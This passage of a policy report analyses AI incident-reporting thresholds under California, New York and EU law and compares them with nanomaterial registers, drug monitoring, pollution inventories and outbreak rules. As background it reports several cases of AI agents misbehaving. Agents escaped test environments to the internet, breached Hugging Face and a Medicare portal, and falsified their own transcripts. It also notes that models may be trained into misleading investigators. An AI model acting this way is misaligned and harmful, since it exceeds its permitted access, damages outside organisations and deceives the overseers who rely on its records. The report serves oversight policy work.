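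A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a reasonable objection to a very broad reporting duty, since the state's AI specialists have little to learn from a criminal tricking an AI company's employee into revealing a password. But a law could exclude such thefts and still cover attacks that a developer's own model carries out against the developer's wishes, and the spokesperson's answer does not explain why those should go unreported.

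The state may still learn about the breach from OpenAI's regular summary to the office, which must include any assessment the company made of the catastrophic risk from internal use of the prototype. This requirement does not extend to an account of what went wrong.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A narrow definition makes compliance hard to check. If the state receives no incident reports, the companies may have had no reportable incidents, or they may have had some and not reported them.

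Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the breach. Newsom's office responded to the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". According to the text published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act requires an annual review, starting in January 2027, of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to take that up separately.

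### Notice to the European Union

OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. GovAI is a research organisation that studies how to govern AI.

European law may not have required the notice. The AI Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, although it includes serious harm to property without California's $1 billion minimum. The Code of Practice sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the examples it gives involve a developer's own model weights. According to The Next Web, the EU's reporting rules also may not cover the model that did most of the work. A likely reason is that the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI had kept this one internal.

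A company unsure whether a European duty to report applies may decide that notifying is safer than staying silent. In California, the officials who receive reports said that none was due. But GovAI considers the EU's rules incomplete because they don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### Deadlines and discovery

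A shorter deadline has limited use if the company has not noticed the incident. OpenAI discovered in August 2026 that a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed in June, and it notified the Australian government on 10 September.

No American state deadline governed that notice, but such a deadline could have required it sooner. OpenAI notified the government 10 to 40 days after discovering the access in August. That would have met California's 15-day deadline only if the discovery came on or after 26 August, and would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline in any case.

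But at least 32 days, and possibly as many as 91, had passed between the access and its discovery. Neither California's deadline nor New York's would have shortened that interval, because neither would have started running before the discovery. Even if OpenAI had reported within 72 hours, the government could not have known before August. It could have learned sooner only if OpenAI had monitored its agents more closely, or if the portal's operators had noticed the intruder themselves, as Hugging Face did.

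Companies monitor for the failures they expect, so poorly understood hazards are likely to take the longest to discover. A law that changes only the reporting deadline does not shorten that delay.

### Proposals to widen the duty

Two of GovAI's seven recommendations would lower the reporting threshold. One would require developers to report near misses, and the other would extend the duty to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together they would remove the two main reasons people have given for considering the Hugging Face breach exempt.

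GovAI also wants more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, and rules about what data developers must preserve. Hugging Face could describe the attack on 16 July but could not identify the model behind it, so a duty on OpenAI to report could not have taken effect until somebody linked the attack to OpenAI. The falsified transcripts show that preservation matters too, because an investigator who has only the agents' own records may be reading something the agents altered.

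GovAI would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan how to fix their failures, somebody would check that they carried out the plans, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. Finally, GovAI proposes trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. This matches Wei and Heim's finding that specialists in other fields agree that reporting one's own near misses should not lead to punishment.

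GovAI supports its case by noting that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, companies and government evaluators, not through the reporting laws. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because California keeps incident reports confidential. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach, the public would not have learned of it directly from the report. Snow's statement at the hearing is better evidence of a gap.

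A duty to report near misses would still need to define "near miss". Agents try forbidden things all the time in tests, and most attempts fail immediately. If every blocked attempt counted, the authority would face the over-reporting that critics of low thresholds fear. A narrower rule could require a report only when an agent gets past a barrier the developer relied on. This rule would have covered the models that reached the internet in May, but not the attempts that ordinary safeguards stopped.

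OpenAI also asked California to amend SB 53, in a statement published on LinkedIn on 21 August and quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls. According to The Next Web, OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

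In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes the company's position on reporting. He wants developers to promptly notify affected parties in writing when a model gets past another organisation's security without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. The rule would apply even if nobody was injured, and it would cover development and evaluation.

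The notice would go to the victim rather than the state, unlike in GovAI's proposal. Hugging Face would have learned sooner whose model had attacked it, but California's officials and other developers would not have been notified. Lehane also supports federal reporting requirements for other serious incidents, but says OpenAI is still working out which ones they should cover.

| Rule | Agents reach the internet but breach nobody | Agents breach another company, as in July |
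|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No report | No report, according to the state |
| New York's original definition, since replaced | Report, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | Report, on the same condition |
| OpenAI's proposal for notices | No notice | Notice to the company affected |
| GovAI's proposal | Report, if it counts as a near miss | Report |

The monitoring in OpenAI's request might shorten the delay before discovery, but it would cost much more than writing a report. The company says its own new safeguards have required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says such requirements could protect established developers by burdening newer ones, but that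 the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI made a similar argument to Newsom a year earlier, when it warned that small companies often could not afford to comply.

As with the paperwork, the burden on small companies matters mainly if legislators extend the duty to models below 10^26 operations.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web doubted that the changes could pass in time. On 9 September Lehane announced OpenAI's support for four other bills that the California legislature had passed, covering independent assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic genes. As he describes them, none would change what counts as a critical safety incident. Newsom's recommendations of 18 November include wider reporting, which suggests he thought the law still needed changing.

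### Reporting without a size threshold

Matias and Zhang object to New York's use of training compute to decide whose incidents count. They argue that a compute threshold cannot account for agents, because what an agent can do depends on more than the size of its model. They would look instead at how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control.

Matias and Zhang point to June 2026, when researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads itself from one device to another) that adapted its strategy as it spread. They consider the worm more worrying than the escape from OpenAI's test environment. They add that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the agents people downloaded were designed to operate in unconstrained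 environments.

Their second argument is about who can notice an incident. A company that runs a model on its own computers can record what the model does, but if it publishes the weights, other people run the model and the company may never hear of a failure. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, to the businesses that build and deploy agents.

Incident reporting suits poorly understood hazards in one respect. Because the event has already happened, it does not matter that developers can estimate compute in advance. If an agent has broken into a hospital's network, nobody needs to know how much compute was used to train the model to decide whether to report the break-in.

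The incidents of 2026 give only partial support to removing the size threshold. The best-known cases involved agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which are among the largest developers, and the Toronto worm was a research demonstration. Large developers may be prominent partly because they have more staff to search their records and more journalists asking them questions. But the dispute over the Hugging Face breach was about severity and the exclusion for evaluations. Under the state's interpretation, a law that dropped the size threshold but kept California's definition of an incident would still not have covered the breach.

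Lehane disagrees. He would apply frontier safety requirements to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and not to start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. California's legislators gave a similar reason in SB 53, but acknowledged that smaller companies' models might later pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation might then be needed. Lehane's argument is more persuasive for audits and continuous monitoring than for a one-page incident report, although even a small company needs some monitoring to know whether it has anything to report.

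The number of reports is a more serious difficulty. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200,000 agent tools are in use and that 1 per cent of them have a reportable incident each year. If each report took an analyst two days, the authority would need about 18 analysts. If 10 per cent had an incident, it would need about 180. The size threshold now limits the number of reports by limiting who has to file them. Without it, the severity threshold alone would have to keep the number down, and legislators would find it harder to include near misses.

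"Autonomy" and "deployment context" are also harder to define than a count of operations. A shop that installs an agent to answer customers' emails may not know which model the agent runs on or whether it would count as autonomous. Matias and Zhang acknowledge that no standards yet exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, and want the state to support their development. They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, a problem with no reliable scientific remedy. Small businesses would be less able than OpenAI to detect such deception.

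A wider duty would also not produce reports from people who deliberately misuse open models, such as someone who releases a worm. For those cases, the authority would have to rely on victims, security companies and the firms that host the affected computers, who may see the damage without knowing that an AI model caused it.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a three-part system that avoids some of these problems. Relevant companies would have to report specified incidents, others could report voluntarily, and members of the public would have a simple way to report. A legislature could keep the size threshold for mandatory reports, lower their severity threshold to include near misses, and accept voluntary and public reports about models of any size. Hugging Face could then have reported the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible or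 how much compute had gone into it.

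## What other fields learned from low thresholds for uncertain hazards

AI reporting laws are too new to show whether a low threshold for a poorly understood hazard produces information that changes decisions. France has run a register of nanomaterials on that principle since 2013, and European regulators have watched new medicines more closely than old ones for about as long. American pollution law and the international rules on disease outbreaks also set very low thresholds, but several of the lowest apply to well-understood dangers, which complicates the comparison.

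### France's register of nanomaterials

A nanomaterial consists largely of particles between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Manufacturers use nanomaterials in paint, food and sunscreen because some substances behave differently at that size. For the same reason, toxicologists cannot assume that a nanomaterial is as safe as the same substance in larger grains.

Since January 2013, France has required any organisation that makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year to declare it. REACH, the EU's general chemicals law, requires registration from one tonne a year, a threshold 10,000 times higher. According to AFP's *France sets requirements for nanoparticles* (2013), the ecology ministry called the rule a precaution because the risk profile of nanomaterials was "still poorly understood".

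Under the French scheme, every organisation above the 100-gram threshold first reports the identity, quantity and intended uses of each substance. The authorities can then ask particular companies for what they know about its toxicity and people's exposure to it. Supporters of early AI reporting often propose something similar, with a short notice first and details later.

The register did reveal substances that REACH would probably have missed. *Study to Assess the Impact of Possible Legislation to Increase Transparency* (Camboni, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) evaluated the register's first year for the European Commission. It identified 258 substances, and the published quantities covered 206 of them. For 88 of these, France's total for each substance was less than a tonne.

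Organisations filed 3,409 declarations of nanoparticulate substances in France in 2013, 14,583 in 2015 and 9,799 in 2025. The 2025 declarations covered only 188 categories of substance, about 52 for each. Much of the repetition comes from the rule that distributors must declare what they pass on. The French ecology ministry's *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l'état nanoparticulaire* (2025) counts 979 distributors and only 59 producers among the 1,096 French organisations that filed in 2024.

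### Missing and copied data

ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health, manages the register. In 2020 it assessed the 52,000 declarations from the first five years. ANSES's *Nanomaterials* (2020) reports that 90 per cent of the data on the materials' physical properties, such as particle size and surface area, were unusable. Only 10 per cent of the declarations gave correct information on how people used the material.

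ANSES blamed much of this on the authorities' decision to let companies answer some questions with "information unavailable" to help them get used to the scheme. Many companies kept giving that answer. A law that makes the first AI report easy to file could fail in the same way unless it also requires the missing details by a fixed date.

From January 2022, companies at the top of a supply chain could no longer give that answer. The French ecology ministry also updated the list of accepted measurement methods. But in the same year, ten declarations from suppliers outside France contained invalid data, such as a particle size of 999 nanometres, about ten times the upper limit for a nanomaterial. French customers may cite a supplier's declaration instead of entering the technical data themselves, and they cannot see most of its contents. According to the ministry, 4,866 French declarations,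 45 per cent of the year's total, repeated the data from those ten.

An authority trying to learn from such reports would have to treat those 4,866 declarations as ten observations, and then discard them, because copied reports take time to read but add no evidence. The same could happen if every business that deploys an AI agent had to report on it and most repeated what the developer had told them.

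The new form did not remove all the faults. ANSES's *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026) examined 10,097 declarations from 2022 and found that about 27 per cent lacked a figure for surface area and that others gave implausible values.

### What the French authorities did with the register

By January 2026, after 13 rounds of declarations, the authorities had never taken the scheme's second step of asking companies for data on toxicity or exposure. This is discouraging, because the low threshold was supposed to show them whom to ask.

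Other public bodies have rarely used the declarations. Since 2013 they have requested extracts a little more than 28 times, or about twice a year, for work such as a study of construction workers' exposure to titanium dioxide. In 2014 the authorities planned to use the data in a study of workers exposed to seven nanomaterials. The *Report on the EpiNano National Program*, from the national public health agency, Santé publique France, still describes the number of exposed workers as undetermined, even though companies declare between 300,000 and 400,000 tonnes of nanomaterials a year. On the form, companies enter the quantity in kilograms but not the number of people who handle the material.

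ANSES's *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle des substances* (2025) concludes that the register now largely traces substances through the supply chain but gives only a patchy picture of uses and exposure. The agency's experts want the law to make risk assessment an explicit purpose of the register. Companies would then have to file separately for each site, which would show where people might be exposed.

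The declarations did help with one policy question. In 2022 the European Commission recommended a new definition of "nanomaterial", and the French government asked ANSES how adopting it would affect the register. ANSES checked a year's declarations against the new wording. Its analysis suggests that about 90 per cent would have stayed in the register and three would very probably have dropped out. The rest were uncertain, mainly because companies had left out the necessary data. ANSES also warned that the new wording is so vague that companies could stop declaring some substances, possibly including silica, one of the most common.

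ANSES could not work out which substances the new definition would add, because the register contains nothing about substances that nobody has to declare. An AI authority would face the same limit. It could use old reports to test a narrower definition of an incident, but it would need another source to test a wider one.

The Commission had ordered the study by Camboni and colleagues because it was considering EU-wide measures, including a register. *A European nano-registry as a reliable database for quantitative risk assessment* (Pavlicek, Part and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Commission chose in 2017 to set up a public information website instead, and how Belgium, Denmark, Sweden and Norway created national registers. These have different thresholds and exemptions, which makes their figures hard to compare. Pavlicek and colleagues still favour a single European register.

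France therefore learned which nanomaterials were on its market and roughly how much of each, but much less about whether they were dangerous. The 100-gram threshold was only partly responsible. A higher threshold would have produced fewer declarations, but declarants would have answered the same questions, and nobody would have been more likely to follow up on their answers.

### What the register cost companies

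Camboni and colleagues surveyed companies and met industry representatives in Paris. Most of the work was measuring the materials, but companies also spent a good deal of time working out whether the law applied to them. Departments within a single company sometimes disagreed about whether a substance was a nanomaterial. The effort was a particular problem for small companies, though the researchers expected it to fall a lot with practice.

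The companies complained mainly about lost trade. Some said that customers had begun asking for "no nano" products to avoid the paperwork. An official estimate of hours spent on forms would not include these lost sales. AI developers could lose sales in the same way if businesses chose a model because it fell below a reporting threshold, whether or not it was safer. However, the evidence comes from companies that disliked the scheme, and the study does not show how many sales they lost.

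Industry also objected that the register covered too many familiar materials. About 80 per cent of the substances declared in the first year had been on the European market before 1981, though Camboni and colleagues could not establish whether companies had sold them in nanoparticle form. Some industry representatives wanted the register to cover only "very innovative" nanomaterials. A threshold based on particle size covers old pigments along with new materials, and a compute threshold would similarly cover models that researchers have studied for years along with surprising new ones.

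### New medicines and the black triangle

A company tests a new medicine on a limited number of patients, so rare side effects may appear only after doctors start prescribing it widely. The UK sets a lower severity threshold for reporting reactions to newer medicines, which it has marked for many years with an inverted black triangle. It asks doctors and patients to report every suspected reaction to these medicines, including mild ones, but only serious reactions to most established medicines.

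The rest of the EU adopted the symbol in 2013, as the UK regulator's notice *Black Triangle (▼) medicines part of an EU-wide scheme* (2013) explains. The European scheme, called additional monitoring, aims to increase reporting for medicines "for which the clinical evidence base is less well developed", according to the European Commission's report on it, published by EU Monitor. Since 2017, companies have had to report non-serious reactions to all their medicines, old and new, to European regulators, so the triangle now serves mainly as a prompt to doctors and patients.

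The list covers new active substances, new biological medicines, medicines that regulators have approved subject to conditions, and any medicine whose maker must carry out a further safety study. Regulators often order such a study after learning of serious reactions, so the list contains some medicines that worry them as well as many they know little about.

A medicine stays on the list for five years or until the EU's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee removes it. The lower threshold is therefore temporary, unlike the French one. At the end of 2019 the list contained 342 medicines.

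### Did the triangle increase reporting?

*Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) compared the number of reports on 11 substances in the year before and the year after each joined the additional monitoring list. After allowing for seasonal patterns and changes in how many people were taking the medicine, the study found no immediate jump in reports for any of the 11.

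Reports then rose gradually for two of the five new substances. Reports for one of them, the hepatitis C drug boceprevir, rose by 10 per cent a month. Over a year, that rate would roughly triple reporting relative to the earlier trend, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 to 18 per cent a month, or 1.4 to 7 times as many reports after a year.

The other was denosumab, which provides the best evidence that the triangle had an effect. The same company sells it as Xgeva, for cancer patients, and as Prolia, mainly for osteoporosis. Only Xgeva was on the list. Reports on Xgeva rose by 13 per cent a month while those on Prolia did not change. The two products have different patients and doctors, so something other than the triangle could explain part of the difference.

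For the six substances that joined the list because of a required safety study, reporting stayed flat or fell. Reports on varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, fell by 16 per cent a month. The triangle is unlikely to have caused the drop. Publicity about a safety problem may have pushed up reporting before the medicine joined the list, and doctors may then have stopped prescribing it to the patients most at risk.

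| Reason for joining the list | Reports rose | No clear change | Reports fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| New substance | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Required safety study | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The study provides the least evidence about the newest medicines. Segec and colleagues needed a year of earlier reports for comparison, and a medicine that joins the list on the day of its approval has none. They also excluded 68 of the 79 eligible substances because these had too few reports. Anyone measuring the effect of an AI reporting law will have the same difficulty with a newly released model. Segec and colleagues suggest introducing such a policy in different regions at different times, so the later regions can serve as a comparison.

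The effect was weak because many people did not know what the triangle meant. EUPATI's *Medicines under additional monitoring*, a training page for patients, cites a survey in which 51 per cent of respondents had seen the symbol and its accompanying statement, including 83 per cent of pharmacists and 30 per cent of patients. In the same research project, one in five people who had reported a reaction misunderstood the scheme. Only 37 per cent of those who had reported on a listed medicine said its status had influenced them.

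The Commission's report, on EU Monitor, cites a finding that 60 per cent of member states did not separately identify reports on medicines under additional monitoring. If an authority lowers a threshold to learn about a particular hazard but mixes the resulting reports with all the others, its analysts may miss what those reports show about the hazard.

It is still unclear whether the triangle helped regulators find harms sooner. Segec and colleagues measured the number of reports, not the speed of discovery. In 2019 the Commission asked the European Medicines Agency and the member states to keep studying the triangle's effect on both.

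### The lowest pollution thresholds

The US Toxics Release Inventory is a public record of industrial pollution. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A factory in a covered industry must report its releases of a listed chemical if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways.

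In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the reporting thresholds for a group of persistent chemicals that build up in living things and are known to be toxic. Most of these thresholds are now 10 or 100 pounds, and the one for dioxins is 0.1 grams. The EPA lowered them because even small releases could accumulate to harmful levels. It chose these chemicals because scientists understood them well enough to know this.

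The lowest thresholds in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) apply to some of the best-studied poisons in the world, so they are not a precedent for lowering thresholds under uncertainty.

The threshold for PFAS is a better precedent. These are synthetic chemicals used in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam, and they break down very slowly. In December 2019 Congress added well over a hundred of them to the TRI, with a reporting threshold of 100 pounds each. Researchers had good evidence that a few were harmful but had barely studied many of the others. Congress was therefore responding partly to this lack of research and partly to the knowledge that PFAS persist and that some of the understudied chemicals' close relatives are toxic.

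In the first year, only a few dozen facilities reported any PFAS. One reason was an exemption that let companies ignore a listed chemical if it made up less than 1 per cent of a mixture. Products often contain PFAS in small concentrations, so the exemption excluded much of what the low threshold should have covered. The EPA removed the exemption for PFAS in 2023. California's exclusion for behaviour that an AI test is designed to elicit could also leave out much of what should be reported if developers read it broadly.

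The TRI is also public, unlike the incident reports that AI developers send to California and New York. Reported releases fell steeply in the years after the EPA began publishing the data, partly because neighbours, journalists and investors could compare factories. Companies also changed how they estimated their releases, so the real fall was probably smaller. Confidential reports cannot create this outside pressure, so they can lead to decisions only if officials act on them.

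### Outbreaks of unknown cause

The International Health Regulations require almost every country to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks. Before their revision in 2005, they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require a report when a new respiratory disease, later named SARS, appeared in southern China in late 2002.

The revised regulations have three routes to a report. A country must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or human influenza caused by a new subtype. For a second group, which includes cholera and Ebola, officials must work through a decision procedure. The same procedure applies to any other event of possible international concern, including one of unknown cause. It consists of four questions:

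- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment.

An unknown cause is a reason to answer yes to the second question. Officials then need one more reason to report the event, such as serious illness or a risk of spread. This threshold is higher than the one for smallpox, where a single case is enough, but much lower than the one under the old rule, which did not count unknown diseases at all.

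New influenza subtypes are an exception. Each is unfamiliar when it first infects people, but the regulations put all of them in the single-case group because earlier subtypes caused pandemics. The drafters could do this because they knew the family of viruses and how it spreads. A similar rule for AI could cover a new kind of cyberattack by a model, but not a hazard unrelated to any known one.

One weakness of this procedure is that the government answering the questions may suffer economically if it answers yes. WHO can therefore act on information from other sources and ask a government to verify it. WHO learned of the outbreak that became the Covid-19 pandemic this way. On 31 December 2019, before WHO had received any formal notification, its office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission and asked the national authorities about it. They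 replied on 3 January. Similarly, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did.

### Gravity and ignorance

Legislators and regulators have set low thresholds either because they knew that a small quantity or a single case could do great harm, or because they did not yet know how harmful something was and wanted to find out.

| Hazard | Low threshold | Ordinary threshold | Reason for the difference |
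|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterials in France | 100 grams a year | 1 tonne a year under REACH | Ignorance |
| New medicines in the UK | Any suspected reaction | Serious suspected reactions | Ignorance |
| Persistent toxic chemicals in the TRI | 0.1 grams to 100 pounds a year | 10,000 or 25,000 pounds a year | Gravity |
| PFAS in the TRI | 100 pounds a year | 10,000 or 25,000 pounds a year | Both |
| Smallpox and three other diseases | One case | Yes to two of four questions | Mainly gravity |

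The reason for a low threshold determines what should happen to it as people learn more. A threshold based on ignorance should rise if the hazard turns out to be mild, which is why a medicine normally loses its black triangle after five years. If the hazard turns out to be severe, the threshold should stay low because of that severity. Smallpox already has a low threshold because it is known to be severe, so more research would not make a single case less urgent.

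The two kinds of report also have different uses. One report of smallpox is enough for officials to start tracing contacts, even if half the details are missing. One report of a mild reaction to a new drug shows almost nothing until analysts can compare it with many others, so those reports need consistent data and someone to study them. The French register had a threshold suited to learning but lacked reliable data and regular follow-up. Investigators have a related problem with banks' suspicious activity reports, because they cannot easily pick out the useful ones.

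AI proposals often combine the two reasons implicitly. The theft of a frontier model's weights should be reported urgently because we already know how thieves might use them. An unexplained change in a model's behaviour should also be reported, because its meaning is unknown. A shared 72-hour deadline would leave too little time to describe the change properly, while a quarterly summary would be far too slow for the theft.

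### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Titanium dioxide is the same substance today as it was in 2013, so a measurement from the first French declarations is still useful if the company measured properly. A medicine also keeps its chemical composition while it is on sale, so regulators can spend five years collecting reports on it and apply what they learn to the next patient.

Five years of additional monitoring would outlast almost any AI model. If reports described only the model, the authority would have to start again with little evidence for each new one. It could learn more from reports on things that carry over from one model to the next, which might also help with models that don't exist yet. Examples include a training method that rewards cheating or a type of test environment that agents have escaped from.

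For many chemicals, more of the substance means more exposure, so a threshold in grams or pounds tracks the danger at least roughly. Training compute is a less reliable guide to the danger of an AI model, and a finished model can be copied at almost no cost. The 100-gram threshold for a nanomaterial is therefore a weaker argument for a low compute threshold than the reporting of mild reactions to a new drug is for a low severity threshold.

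Doctors and patients can notice a drug's side effects without the manufacturer's help, and the black triangle prompts them to report what they notice. It has no equivalent for AI models that a company uses only internally, because these have no outside users. For such models, the law has to require the developer to report.

Checking reports should be easier for AI than for nanomaterials. About 1,100 French organisations file nanomaterial declarations, and most are distributors with little technical knowledge of what they sell. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they employ many of the people best able to explain a strange result. An authority could call each company about missing figures. Similar calls would have prevented some of the faults ANSES found in the nanomaterial declarations.

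The outbreak rules may be the closest model for AI incidents because they require reports of events before anyone has identified the cause. A legislature could ask developers whether an event was serious, whether it was unexpected, and whether it could recur in other models or affect other organisations, and require a report if at least two of the four answers were yes. In May 2026, OpenAI discovered that models were reaching the open internet from a test environment. That event would probably have met the standard because it was unexpected and put outsiders at risk. A single odd answer in a test would usually meet only one condition. Developers would have as much reason as governments to answer no, so the authority would also need WHO's power to take reports from others and demand a reply from the developer.

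## How tiers are revised as evidence accumulates

A threshold for a poorly understood hazard is partly a guess and will need correction. The Institute for Law & AI argues that every threshold eventually becomes obsolete, so lawmakers should plan for quick and regular updates. They can index the threshold to a trend, review it on a schedule, change it after a trigger event, let it expire unless renewed, or move a single hazard to another tier.

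### Indexing and scheduled review

Indexing a threshold lets it change without a new decision. A law could state its limit in "effective compute", for example, which adjusts for better training methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that there is no agreed way to calculate this. The result also depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. If training efficiency doubles every nine months, a threshold of 10^26 operations should fall to 6.3 × 10^24 after three years. Reason Foundation uses a doubling time of 16 months, which would leave the threshold at 2.1 × 10^25, more than three times as high.

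A reporting threshold can be indexed to fall as training gets more efficient, so that it still covers models with a known dangerous ability, or to rise with the largest training runs, so that it still covers the least familiar models. Neither method adjusts the threshold for evidence about harm or for better defences against it.

The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 tied its threshold to performance instead. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, it would have covered any model that people could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test avoids choosing a rate, but somebody has to judge each model's expected performance. Legislators later replaced it with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which could only narrow the law's coverage.

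A scheduled review lets officials consider any kind of evidence. In a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how federal agencies work, every agency said that periodic reviews had improved its rules at least sometimes. Reviews were more likely to improve rules when the underlying science was changing, and agencies were more likely to carry them out when they were set at fixed intervals. The agencies were assessing their own work, so their answers may be too favorable.

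Reviews need to cover the metric as well as the threshold, because a metric can stop working. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by their theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the metric became obsolete, and the controls had little effect for several years.

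### Revision after an event

California is trying to revise its law because of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI said on 21 July 2026 was linked to its own tests. On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that he wanted critical safety incidents to include losses of control like that one. The recommendations, which came two months later, would expand incident reporting and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

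By the start of December, four lawmakers had drafted bills, but the legislature had passed none of them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Newsom would prefer a special session, in which new laws could take effect immediately. Only his successor, Xavier Becerra, is likely to be able to call one. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the definition that had left the breach unreported was still in force.

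Trigger events also tend to lower thresholds rather than raise them. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. A year without such incidents would be unlikely to prompt an urgent review. A threshold that turns out to be too low will therefore probably stay in place unless the law also schedules a review or sets an expiry date.

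### Who can change the thresholds

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, without reopening the Act itself. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. Maldonado notes that the article mentions more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons for a change. Under Article 97, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The amendment then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet.

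The Commission can also reclassify a single model. Under Article 52, a developer whose model it has designated as posing systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give "objective, detailed and new reasons".

California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must tell the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14* lists what the department must take into account:

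- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards;
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them;
- how simple the definition is to apply;
- whether outsiders can verify the result.

The department must also assess recent evidence, but nothing on this list covers how well people understand the hazards. Compute meets the last three criteria better than capability tests do, because developers can run those tests only after some training and outsiders find them hard to check.

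The first recommendations do not seem to have appeared. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page that tracks reports owed to the legislature, showed no filing in August 2026. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department would review only public comments received before 1 June, so none of them could have mentioned the July breach. The emergency office's first annual summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027, too late for the department to rely on the published version, though the office may share individual reports with other agencies.

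*SB 1047* would have given the state more power by requiring an agency to issue regulations updating the definition every year, subject to approval by a new board.

In New York, DIGIT can consider additional reporting requirements when it writes rules. State agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days. They can adopt an emergency rule immediately, but it lapses after 90 days unless they renew it or complete the ordinary procedure. DIGIT could therefore lower a reporting threshold fairly quickly, but it would have more trouble raising one because a regulation generally cannot override a definition in the statute it implements.

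| Regime | Who can change the threshold | What they can change | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Compute figure, benchmarks and indicators | 10^25 stays |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, on the department's advice | Anything, but the annual review covers three definitions | 10^26 stays |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency, with a board's approval | Compute figures | The old figures would have stayed |
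| New York RAISE Act | Legislature; DIGIT by rule | DIGIT can add reporting requirements | The statute's definitions stay |

If Congress passes a federal law, an agency's power to revise the thresholds will depend on the law's wording. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts need not accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of the Department of Energy, which decided in 2010 that "small electric motors" included some motors of up to 3 horsepower. A court upheld that decision under the old doctrine but might not today. Congress would therefore need to authorise threshold changes explicitly. If it authorised the agency to change only the compute figure, the agency might be unable to switch to a better measure.

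Federal rulemaking can take several months to several years. Congress can shorten the process by letting the agency put a rule into effect first and take comments afterwards.

### What a clean record can prove

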